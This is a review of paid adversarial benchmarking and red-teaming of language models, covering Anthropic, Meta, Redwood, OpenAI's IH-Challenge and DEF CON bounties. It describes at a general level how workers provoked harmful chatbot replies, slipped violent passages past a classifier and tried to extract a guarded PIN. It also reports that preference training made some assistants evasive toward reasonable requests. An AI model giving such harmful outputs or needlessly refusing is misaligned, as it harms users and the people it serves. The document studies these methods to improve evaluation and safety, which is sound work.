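| Tricky grammar, implied meaning or wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
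| Outside facts or judgments of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Many examples combined several kinds. One text describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The worker wrote that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The statement is correct if "it" can mean either film and the year is 2019. The trick is clever, but the recorded answer was out of date by 2020.

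Williams and colleagues suggested that examples involving numbers became rarer because each new target had trained on the previous round's examples and improved at them. Requesters hope for this when they retrain the target, but the third round also introduced new kinds of text. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia, 17.2% of those based on news, 10.5% of those based on how-to instructions and 3.5% of those based on fiction.

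Every passage in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, but only 200 of the 1,200 third-round examples did. These figures imply that numbers mattered in about 40% of the third round's Wikipedia examples, almost the same share as before. The large fall in the overall share therefore seems to come from the new texts. The share of Wikipedia examples needing basic inference also stayed at about 42% from the second round to the third.

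The rise in basic inference between the first two rounds is better evidence that the target model matters, because both rounds used Wikipedia. The second round replaced BERT with RoBERTa and used more training data, so the rise could reflect the new model's weaknesses or a change in what workers tried. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it covers only confirmed model failures, not the attempts that didn't fool the model.

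At this broad level, Adversarial NLI doesn't look especially narrow. But Williams and colleagues labelled only adversarial data, so their results can't be used to compare its variety with that of a standard dataset. A broad category can also hide repetition. "Numbers", for example, could cover hundreds of questions about someone's age.

### The case against adversarial benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that choosing questions current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a useful benchmark. They wanted benchmarks to test the full range of skills a task requires, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real improvements, and discourage socially biased models. Choosing examples because a model fails on them guarantees none of these. The later study by Phang and colleagues,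 who included Bowman, gave the argument some experimental support.

One of their objections is that an adversarial benchmark can reward researchers for building a model that differs from the target without being better. In the two-model example, Model B has an advantage over a model related to A because B's mistakes are less like A's. A developer could seek that advantage deliberately, for instance by avoiding the target's training data.

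Their other main objection is that the benchmark won't test skills the target already has. If the target always answers questions about dates correctly, the benchmark will contain no such questions, and a later model that is bad at dates will lose no points. The data from Kaushik and colleagues show a milder version of this, with questions beginning with "when" making up 13% of the standard validation set but only 4% of the set that had fooled BERT. A new model that got all of these wrong would lose 13 points on the standard set and 4 on the adversarial one.

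Bowman and Dahl preferred to improve ordinary benchmarks with better collection methods, more careful labelling and many more examples. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy takes about 100 times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour.

The best argument for keeping some adversarial data is that finding errors with ordinary questions can take a lot of checking. If a model answers 98% of ordinary questions correctly, a requester has to check about 5,000 of them to find 100 errors, while skilled workers trying to fool the model may find 100 much sooner. Those errors are useful for studying what goes wrong, but researchers can't use them to tell whether the model makes more mistakes than other models.

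Bowman and Dahl also thought adversarial competitions could be useful for comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. For example, a requester could give similar groups of workers the same pay and time to attack Models A and B, then compare how many verified failures each group found. Because each group targets its own model's weaknesses, neither model gains an advantage from being unlike a shared target. The result still depends on the workers' skill and on which attacks they know.

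### Changing the target or using several

Kiela and colleagues replied to objections like these when they introduced Dynabench. They argued that if workers keep attacking new targets, they will eventually expose each one's biases.

Changing the target model helps keep a benchmark from becoming too easy, but it doesn't make the ranking fair. Over all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the RoBERTa model trained on standard data scored 31.1% and its BERT counterpart scored 19.8%, which matches their order on ordinary examples. Over the last two rounds alone, BERT would have scored higher. The combined ranking depends on how often each kind of model was the target and how many examples each round contributes.

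Workers would eventually find the gaps only if they kept looking for new weaknesses and the requester could pay for enough rounds. Shirali and colleagues found no guaranteed gain from this kind of loop after the third round, even with workers who find every mistake.

Kiela and colleagues also proposed using several target models with different designs. In the two-model example, a test made of every question that fools A or B has 250 questions. A scores 60% and B scores 20%, which now ranks them correctly. But suppose a new model, C, gets 20% of all questions wrong, and its errors are unrelated to those of A and B. C would score about 80% on this test, well above A, despite making twice as many mistakes as A on ordinary questions.

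In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured this problem in a test of whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. They paid linguists only for sentences that fooled at least two models from a panel of five: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. They left the companies' strongest models off the panel so that the test wouldn't be built around those models' weaknesses. Two other linguists checked each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and about 83% passed.

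The panel models finished at the bottom of the grammar ranking. To see how much of this came from selection, Burkert and colleagues rescored each company's models using only sentences that had qualified without relying on that company's panel model. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and the best model reached only 0.36. After rescoring, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. Grok 4.1 Fast's place on the panel had also lowered the relative scores of two later Grok models that were not on it.

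Google's models gained just 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01. Using five targets therefore didn't noticeably distort the scores of the companies at the top of the ranking, but it did put some others at a disadvantage. Rescoring is a useful check for any requester who uses several targets, but it can't correct for models that don't exist yet, and Kiela and colleagues admitted they had no way to do so.

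Their advice to include a good ordinary test is a better answer to Bowman and Dahl. A model that has lost a basic skill will lose points on the ordinary test even if the adversarial questions never test that skill. But relying on the ordinary test for a fair comparison means accepting part of the objection.

### Comparing models with people

Another approach is to check whether the questions are harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score for this called AdvScore. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The chance of a correct answer is

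1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When γ is close to zero, skill makes little difference, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question.

The score for each question is then

AdvScore = (h − m) / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

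Here h is the estimated chance that a person of above-average skill answers correctly, and m is the same for an above-average model. The term δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly. The term κ, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards questions that separate strong respondents from weak ones. If h is 0.8, m is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and κ is 0.9, the score is about 0.52. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

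Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to compare four adversarial datasets, based on answers from people and ten models released up to 2024. Their own set of 182 trivia questions, AdvQA, scored 0.31. TrickMe, an older set of trivia questions, scored 0.13, much lower than with 2020 models. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means they had become easier for the models than for people. Researchers can therefore use AdvScore to detect when questions that once fooled models no longer expose a weakness relative to people.

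The score also lets a requester avoid rewarding questions that nobody can answer, since these get low scores even if they fool every model. Sung and colleagues gave prizes to the writers whose questions scored highest, though they calculated the scores only after the questions had been written. They had recruited trivia experts because crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions in early trials.

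The penalty for disagreement is fairly weak, reducing a question's score by a third at most because δ can't exceed 0.5. The requester still needs people to check for ambiguity, and collecting enough answers from skilled people is expensive.

AdvScore doesn't remove the bias against the target either. It estimates each model's skill from the answers in the dataset, so if the dataset contains only questions that Model A got wrong, A will look like the weakest model. A requester could correct this by adding ordinary questions that all the models answer, but would then need an ordinary benchmark too.

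### Is selection or pay to blame?

A test could become narrow because the requester keeps only the questions that fool the target, or because the bonus leads workers to write similar questions. Phang and colleagues showed in filtering experiments that selection can distort rankings without any bonus, but they didn't measure whether it also made the subject matter less varied.

The trial by Kaushik and colleagues helps separate the effect of keeping only successful attacks from the effect of how people write when they try to fool a model. BERT, as originally trained, gave exactly the recorded answer to 32.5% of the standard questions, 29.6% of a random sample of questions from workers trying to fool it, and none of the questions that had fooled it. RoBERTa, which wasn't a target, scored 32.7%, 28.6% and 7.3% on the same sets. Keeping only the successful attacks therefore accounted for about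 84% of RoBERTa's drop between the first set and the last, although some questions in the last set may have had wrong answer keys.

The way people wrote had a larger effect on what the questions were about. The standard set contained 98 more "when" questions than the set that fooled BERT. Of those 98, 45 were already missing from the random draw, before the requester discarded the failed attacks. Discarding those attacks removed the other 53. For "who" questions, the difference was 61, and 38 of those were already missing from the random draw.

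Even this doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because no group in the trial tried to fool a model for flat pay. Workers might have avoided dates just as often without a bonus. Bonuses don't always reduce variety either. In the 20-round experiment by Wallace, Williams and colleagues, workers who earned bonuses wrote more varied statements than those who had no model to fool.

Burkert and colleagues tried to limit repetition by letting each linguist use a particular error in at most two sentences. They had no comparison group without the limit, so its effect is unknown.

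## How have crowdworkers been paid to draw harmful outputs?

When a worker tries to draw a harmful reply out of a chatbot, someone has to judge without an answer key whether the reply was harmful, and people often disagree. The worker may also have to read and write disturbing text to get paid.

Between 2020 and 2022, three organisations published detailed accounts of paying people to draw harmful outputs from models. Anthropic and Meta hired people to provoke chatbots, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, hired people to get violent story passages past a filter. None of the accounts describes a bonus for each success. The models were far weaker than today's.

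### Anthropic's red-team dataset

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers in the United States. Each attack was a conversation with an AI assistant, usually of one to four turns. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, which was then California's minimum wage. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and earned $20 an hour. Workers' pay did not depend on whether the assistant produced a harmful output.

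Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 an attack. They rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each attack they judged a success cost about $4.40.

The researchers asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics, but didn't define harm. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Workers wrote a short description of their plan before each attack and rated their success from 0 to 4 afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different models without telling them which one they faced.

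### How choosing the worse reply trained a model

At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances to get a bad reply. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model that scores each reply in the context of its conversation, with higher scores for less harmful replies.

Preference models usually learn by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

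P(A is less harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of replies A and B. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the preference model gives A a 73% chance of being the less harmful reply. Training then widens the gap between the scores if the worker chose B as the more harmful reply, and narrows it if the worker chose A.

The worker has to choose even if both replies are harmless, so a failed attack still produces a comparison, which is one reason to pay for it. But the choice may be close to random in that case, and the comparison doesn't record how bad either reply was.

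Anthropic trained the preference model on the 17,739 attacks against its largest prompted model, which had 52 billion parameters and whose only safety measure was examples of good behaviour in its prompt. Anthropic then used the preference model's scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two that scored best. In reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained the assistant further, rewarding it for replies that scored well.

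Workers found the rejection-sampling models especially hard to attack. The evidence for reinforcement learning is more mixed. Larger models trained this way got better harmlessness scores, but those scores came from the same kind of preference model used to train them. The workers' ratings showed no clear improvement with size.

### Repetition without a success bonus

About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's data, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 for the others. At the Mechanical Turk rate, a worker would earn between $930 and $1,180 for 620 attacks. Anthropic's data was this concentrated without a bonus for fooling the model. Such a bonus should concentrate the work among fewer people, but a few prolific workers don't prove that it has distorted the data.

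Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific or unusually skilled workers had distorted the comparison between models, and the main results held. That check doesn't show whether the prolific workers made the attacks less varied.

Some workers wrote one sentence as a template and made new attacks by changing a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues blamed the pay, because a fixed sum for each set rewards speed.

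A template has to succeed fairly often to be worth reusing under a fooling bonus, but workers paid a flat rate for each set can profit from repeating an attack that never works, as long as it is quick. The hourly workers had no such reason to rush, but the paper doesn't compare the variety of their attacks with that of the other workers, or say how common templates were. The dataset shows that flat pay doesn't prevent repetition, but not whether a bonus would have caused more.

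The attacks were also spread unevenly across topics. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks about terrorism, self-harm, child abuse or human trafficking were less common. Reviewers also often chose "Other", so the list left out much of what people tried.

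Some of this unevenness was acceptable because it came from protecting workers, who were free to avoid any topic they found upsetting. But the dataset also contained no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, even though the models had trained on code, and Anthropic's own staff found other kinds of attack missing from it. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, but weren't sure they had struck the right balance.

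The experiments by Feffer and colleagues, in which AI models wrote the attacks, suggest that instructions could explain part of such a gap. Changing the area of risk named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. A requester may find few harms of some kind because the instructions didn't lead anyone to look for them.

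### Meta's hostile conversations

Facebook's AI researchers had already run a similar task on Mechanical Turk. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) describes the 5,784 conversations they collected, most of which had 14 messages and were much longer than Anthropic's. Workers had to chat naturally while trying to get unsafe replies. After each reply, they estimated how much of the population would consider it unsafe: nearly nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. The description of the task gives no rate of pay.

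The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, and the newer one steered workers away from obvious profanity. It doubled the odds that a worker would mark the chatbot's reply as unsafe, but the odds that people who read the conversation later would do the same rose by only about 20%. If workers had earned bonuses based on their own judgement, the requester would have paid for many more replies that later readers didn't consider unsafe.

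Xu and colleagues thought the workers' judgement deserved extra weight because someone taking part in a conversation is usually more engaged with it than someone reading it afterwards. They counted a reply as unsafe if at least half of the people who judged it said so, or if the worker alone estimated that at least half the population would find it unsafe. This rule is sensible when nobody earns money from the label, but with a success bonus it would let workers award the bonus to themselves.

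Workers got better with practice. Each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, perhaps because workers were learning that chatbot's weaknesses. Those who did well were also more likely to come back. The odds of drawing an unsafe reply in a worker's first task were about 10% higher for each additional task they went on to complete. Successful workers may have enjoyed the task more or found it quicker, and either could keep them working without a bonus.

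The researchers used the conversations to train a classifier that detects offensive messages. Its F1 score on similar conversations was 80.8, compared with 60.7 for a classifier of the same size trained only on older data. Its scores on three older test sets were 1.5 to 2 points lower.

They then attached the classifier to a chatbot, which changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged the user's message or the chatbot's own planned reply. On a test of 180 hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 55.0% to 94.4%. Most of that gain didn't depend on the new data. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reported 87.2% safe replies with a classifier trained without the new conversations. Adding them still cut unsafe replies by more than half, from 12.8% to 5.6%, but on this small test that is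 a difference of only 13 replies.

### Redwood's violent stories

Redwood's *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) targeted a narrower kind of harm, injury to fictional characters. A language model continued short passages of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier blocked any continuation it classified as containing an injury. Workers wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier would let through, and they could submit a passage only when its injury score fell below 5%.

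A third party handled the contracts, so the researchers didn't know what the workers earned per hour. It is unclear whether someone who spent an hour without success lost money. But the rule for submitting passages put some pressure on workers even without a bonus, because they had nothing to submit until the classifier failed.

Many of the passages that got past the classifier were poor examples. Other people labelled only 46% of the 1,492 passages in the first adversarial training set as injurious. A worker who can submit a passage only when the classifier rates it as non-injurious can easily do so by leaving it unclear whether anyone is hurt. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that workers tended to write borderline or ambiguous passages, especially against the stronger classifiers.

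The researchers retrained the classifier over three rounds, using passages that workers wrote or edited and paraphrases that a language model produced. They then measured how long workers took to find a new failure.

| Time per successful attack | Original classifier | After three rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Without an editing tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With an editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

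At $20 an hour, each success with the tool would cost $4.33 in labour against the original classifier and $8.67 against the final one. The remaining failures were also less serious. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per classifier, without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled, and gave lower ratings to those that fooled the later classifiers.

This may overstate how safe the final classifier was. When the researchers attacked it, they found passages describing more direct injuries than those the workers found, partly because they searched in different ways. A worker who only needs to make the classifier fail has little reason to look for a worse failure after finding a mild one.

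The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test of about 100,000 passages, the original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. The original classifier made so few errors that random testing could hardly have detected an improvement. Both classifiers also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. This mattered little here because the model could write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

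### Disagreement about harm

Anthropic's researchers measured how far people agreed on whether an attack had worked. They took 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers rate each one on the same scale from 0 to 4. They then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

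A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the attacker and the three reviewers together, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 or 4 as success. Leaving out the attacker as well raised it only to 0.55, so attackers exaggerating their success can't explain most of the disagreement.

Suppose workers and reviewers each judge 35% of attacks successful. Two people would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and the kappa of 0.49 would raise that to about 77%. But when a worker judges an attack successful, a reviewer would agree only 67% of the time. If a requester paid a bonus only when one reviewer agreed, an honest worker would be refused it for about a third of the attacks they thought had succeeded. Paying on the worker's own word would avoid that unfairness but give workers a reason to exaggerate.

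Meta found similar levels of agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.53 for whether a message was offensive and 0.41 for the kind of offence it contained.

A precise definition of harm helps, but labellers still disagree about some adversarial passages. Redwood told its labellers to count an injury only if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary passages, partly because most of these obviously contained no injury, and on 10.2% of adversarial passages. Workers trying to get past a classifier end up writing close to the line between harmful and harmless, where a definition is hardest to apply.

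It also matters who judges the outputs. Of the 115 Anthropic workers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, and about two-thirds had a degree, roughly twice the share in the US population. Meta's labellers were all English speakers in the United States. Xu and colleagues warned that a consensus rule can miss offence to minority groups. Suppose a chatbot uses a coded insult that only one reviewer in ten recognises. Most panels of three would call the reply harmless, and a worker whose pay depended on their verdict would earn nothing for finding it. A bonus that requires a majority therefore discourages workers from looking for harms that only a few people recognise.

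Judging some harms also takes expert knowledge. If an assistant gives instructions for something dangerous, an ordinary worker can't tell whether the instructions would work, and could sincerely claim a success for a confident answer that was nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could judge such replies, and suggested asking outside organisations with the right expertise to attack the models.

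### Evasive replies

Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models were hard to attack partly because they avoided harm by giving evasive replies. Bai and colleagues had described this tendency in an earlier Anthropic paper on the same models.

The way workers compared replies may help explain this. Suppose a user wants revenge on a noisy neighbour. One reply suggests damaging the neighbour's car, another declines to discuss it, and a third suggests mediation. If the worker sees the first two, the first is clearly worse, so the preference model learns to score the refusal higher. If the worker sees the refusal and the suggestion of mediation, neither is harmful, so the choice shows almost nothing about which is more useful. Over thousands of comparisons, a refusal is almost never the worse reply.

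Rejection sampling then magnifies any preference for refusals. Suppose that one in eight of the assistant's replies is a refusal and that the preference model always scores refusals highest. Among 16 independent replies, there is a 61% chance of at least two refusals, in which case the worker sees only refusals.

Anthropic tried to counter this by having workers judge which replies were more helpful in a separate task, and training the preference model on both kinds of judgement. Ganguli and colleagues reported that this eased the conflict without making the preference model less accurate about harm. But their remark about evasiveness was an impression, and they didn't measure how often the models dodged a reasonable question.

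Meta's chatbot was designed to change the subject whenever its classifier detected offensive language. In friendly conversations it did this in only 0.3% of its replies, and people found it about as engaging as the chatbot without a filter. When the researchers added a second classifier to steer the chatbot away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, the share of safe replies on the hostile test rose from 94.4% to 96.6%. This classifier intervened about three times as often as the first, and Xu and colleagues reported in the longer version of their paper that it made the chatbot less engaging when used on its own.

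A worker who earns money only for harmful replies has no reason to report a needless refusal. The requester also couldn't tell from success bonuses whether a model had become safer or merely less willing to answer. To find out, the requester has to pay for ordinary questions too and have someone judge how useful the answers are.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of these projects randomly assigned workers to different kinds of pay, and the projects differed in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of pay. For example, Anthropic let workers decide what counted as harm, while Meta gave them a list of categories of offence with a definition for each.

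The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. Of the 228 works in the review by Feffer and colleagues, only 38 describe exercises with human attackers. These exercises lasted from half an hour to two weeks, and the participants ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals, so a difference in results between a paid crowd and a group of experts could come from skill, time or pay. In the experiments that followed the review, the researchers used the instructions from the Anthropic and Meta projects but left out incentives, because the attacker was an AI, which isn't paid.

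The missing experiment would give similar people the same model and instructions but pay some by the hour, some by the conversation and some for each confirmed success. Public competitions and bounties pay for success, but they attract different people than crowdwork does and usually set different tasks.

### Exposure to disturbing material

People who try to provoke a model have to read its worst replies, and often have to write something unpleasant first. Reviewers read harmful conversations they didn't choose. Anthropic's researchers thought the reviewers faced the greater risk, so they gave them more protection. They used only Upwork freelancers for the reviews, kept in daily contact with them through a group chat, and let them preview a conversation and skip it.

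They also paid reviewers at least $20 an hour. Safety professionals from large technology companies had told them to pay for time instead of setting quotas, because worrying about meeting a quota adds to the stress of seeing harmful material. But most of the attackers worked on Mechanical Turk and were paid by the set. They got clear warnings, advice to take breaks, and encouragement to stay within their own tolerance for risk.

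A survey of the reviewers found little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and several said the work was fun. But the survey drew only 49 responses from 15 people, all of whom had chosen to do the work, and the researchers sent it out irregularly. People who found the material unbearable might have left before answering. Ganguli and colleagues also said, based on surveys and informal feedback, that the attackers enjoyed the task.

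Success pay could lower the earnings of workers who protect themselves by avoiding upsetting topics. Suppose a conversation pays $1.70 plus $1.00 for a success, and a worker succeeds 50% of the time with a topic that upsets them and 20% of the time with one that doesn't. Choosing the milder topic lowers their average earnings by 14%, from $2.20 to $1.90 a conversation. Under flat pay, the milder topic would cost them money only if it took longer.

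A bonus wouldn't always push people towards the most disturbing subjects. In Anthropic's sample, attacks about lying and cheating, which are among the easier subjects to read about, succeeded relatively often. The pressure depends on where the model is weak, which neither the worker nor the requester knows in advance. This pressure would probably grow as models improved. In the Redwood project, the time needed for each success eventually doubled, so a worker paid only for successes would have had to spend twice as long with violent text to earn the same amount.

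The people who do this work may also have little power to refuse it. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, found that testing generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than testing traditional software. It describes the work as sidelined and increasingly done by people from marginalised groups. According to one account in the study, the teams that dealt with AI-generated pornography were mostly men at first, but women gradually took over all of the red-teaming.

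Requesters can at least tell people what to expect. Qian, Yang and colleagues held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms for *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), which appeared at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The groups had different expectations about how to communicate risk. A related paper, *Locating Risk* (2025), focuses on the task designers.

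Warning workers is harder for red-teaming than for labelling, because the disturbing text doesn't exist when they accept the job, so the requester can only list likely subjects. If there is a success bonus, that list wouldn't tell workers that they may have to return to the same upsetting material many times to earn the advertised amount. An honest warning would therefore include the success rate and typical earnings of people who had stayed with milder topics.

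Using AI to write the attacks doesn't remove the problem, because people still have to check the results. Feffer and colleagues' attacks all came from AI models, but the researchers still had to read narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a selection of the output.

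## What do prizes, pooled bounties and games change?

Under flat pay or a fooling bonus, one worker's success doesn't reduce another's pay. In a contest, only the best or first entries earn anything. This changes who takes part, which ideas they try and how much they tell each other.

### Risk, speed and secrecy

Suppose ten people compete for a $1,000 prize. Whoever finds the most failures wins, and people who tie split the prize. A known trick reliably produces 10 failures. A new idea produces 30 failures one time in five and otherwise none. If the requester paid $10 per failure instead, the trick would earn $100 and the new idea an average of $60, so everyone would use the trick.

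In the contest, if all ten people used the trick, each would get $100. Anyone who switched to the new idea would win the whole prize one time in five, for an average of $200. If all ten tried new ideas, they would again average $100, but someone who went back to the trick would win whenever the other nine failed, for an average of $134. A contest should therefore produce a mix of safe and risky attempts.

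Contests also attract people who think they can win. Feyisetan and Simperl (2019), in *Beyond monetary incentives*, note that entrants in programming and data contests tend to be technically skilled and often care more about their reputation than the prize. They also ran contests in which paid crowdworkers labelled names in Twitter posts for a fixed period. A live leaderboard ranked workers by the amount and estimated quality of their work, and only the top one, five or ten earned money.

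In Feyisetan and Simperl's experiment, workers produced labels about twice as fast as in an earlier project without a contest. Workers tended to leave when their leaderboard position made losing look likely, and paying more winners kept more workers in the contest. Feyisetan and Simperl warned that quality might suffer on some kinds of labelling. Their experiment is better evidence about speed than about risk-taking, because labelling names gives workers little opportunity to try risky ideas.

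Contests encourage secrecy, which is a drawback if the requester wants to fix problems quickly. A worker who earns a bonus for fooling the model loses little by telling a friend about a trick, but a contestant who does so helps a rival. A contestant who finds a serious weakness on the first day may keep it quiet until the deadline. Organisers can at least get contestants to explain their methods afterwards. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the report on a tournament about secure AI coding, refers readers to the competing teams' papers for the details.

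### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Contest organisers can rank entries by something other than the number of failures. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo. Small models usually did so, while larger ones more often corrected the typo.

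The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, explain why the task mattered and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. Reviewers judged the entries on six criteria.

| Criterion | What the grand prize required |
|---|---|
| Strength | Performance on public models fell with every increase in size |
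| Generality | The trend appeared in every model tested, public or private |
| Importance | The failure had major implications for using or developing models safely |
| Novelty | The trend was new, surprising and informative about language models |
| Coverage | The examples included almost all the important forms of the task |
| Reproducibility | The trend was at least as strong when someone rebuilt the task from its description |

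Two of these criteria guard against tests built around one model's weaknesses. Entrants could choose examples that GPT-3 happened to fail, but the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Rebuilding a task from its description would expose an entrant who had kept only the examples that showed the trend.

The organisers also had to check the answers, because larger models would do worse on true-or-false questions if the labels were swapped. Crowdworkers answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the recorded answers at least 98% of the time.

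The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prizes, mainly because the entries hadn't convincingly shown that the failures would matter in the real world. At the advertised rates, they paid $55,000 of a possible $250,000. That averages about $556 per submission, or $14 an hour if each took 40 hours. A demanding standard limits what the requester spends, but entrants who miss it go unpaid, as happened with most submissions here.

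The two rounds reduced that risk a little, because first-round entrants received reviewers' comments and results from other models and could improve their work before the final deadline.

Some of the trends didn't last. GPT-4 did well on several winning tasks, and on others Google's PaLM models got worse as they grew larger and then improved. Testing on private models showed that a failure wasn't limited to GPT-3, but it couldn't show that later models would fail too.

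### A bounty that grows with the number of attackers

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, from March 2026, used a pooled bounty to test whether models follow the right instructions when two sets conflict. For example, a developer might tell a model never to reveal a PIN, and an attacker posing as a user might try to get it. OpenAI assigned each of its 127 workers ten targets. Each target paired one of three systems with one of 19 kinds of task, and no worker got the same kind of task twice.

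OpenAI added $30 to a target's bounty for every worker assigned to that target. Most targets had 17 workers, which made the bounty $510. The workers who succeeded split the bounty, and the others received only their base pay.

The table compares this with a fixed bonus of $83 per success, which would cost about the same on the weakest system. The last two columns assume that 17 equally skilled workers succeed independently, winners take equal shares, and OpenAI keeps any bounty nobody wins.

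| System | Success rate per task | Average attempts per task | Average income per worker from the pooled bounty | Average income from an $83 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | $30 | $30 |
| Hardened version | 11.7% | 52 | $26 | $10 |
| Hardened version with a monitor | 7.1% | 43 | $21 | $6 |

Under the fixed bonus, workers' average income falls in proportion to their success rate. With a pooled bounty, each winner gets a larger share when there are fewer winners, so average income falls only because sometimes nobody wins. Nobody would win on about 12% of targets with the hardened model and 29% with the monitor, a second check that blocks replies it classifies as breaking the rules. A pooled bounty also means the requester doesn't have to guess how hard each system will be to attack.

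The rise from 33 to 52 attempts fits this account, but part of it could have happened even if nobody tried harder. If people stop once they succeed, they will make more attempts against a stronger model. Adding the monitor made success rarer still, yet the average fell to 43 attempts, so some workers may have given up sooner. OpenAI didn't try another form of pay on the same targets, so the test can't show how much the bounty contributed.

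OpenAI wanted workers to keep their methods to themselves. If one person finds an attack and 16 others copy it, the success rate no longer shows how many people could have found it alone. Secrecy therefore makes sense when the aim is to measure how hard a system is to attack. A requester who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible might prefer workers to share, because one person can build on another's idea. Splitting a prize can also spread people across different targets, but here OpenAI had assigned the targets.

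A program could grade the tasks, which avoids most of the trouble with ambiguous failures but limits the method to rules that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains the PIN.

### Paying for a pattern instead of a single failure

The organisers of a public bounty at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference wanted evidence of general flaws, whereas contestants the year before had looked for single examples of models behaving badly. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* said participants would prepare "real model evaluations".

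Participants tested OLMo, an openly available language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and replies. Under the basic rule in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a report earned money if it led to a change in the model's documentation. The main document was the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. Because the Allen Institute was helping to judge reports about its own model, participants could appeal to the event's organisers.

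One claim in the model card was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single harmful reply is consistent with that claim. If the refusal rate were 95%, four or more harmful replies to 20 such questions would occur only 1.6% of the time, so that result would be good evidence against the claim. The calculation holds only if participants report every attempt. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide attempts that failed to produce a harmful reply.

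Many participants came from computer security, where a single working attack is normally enough, and they submitted single prompts. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* reports that after half a day the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 award for one valid prompt that contradicted the model card. They then reassessed every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

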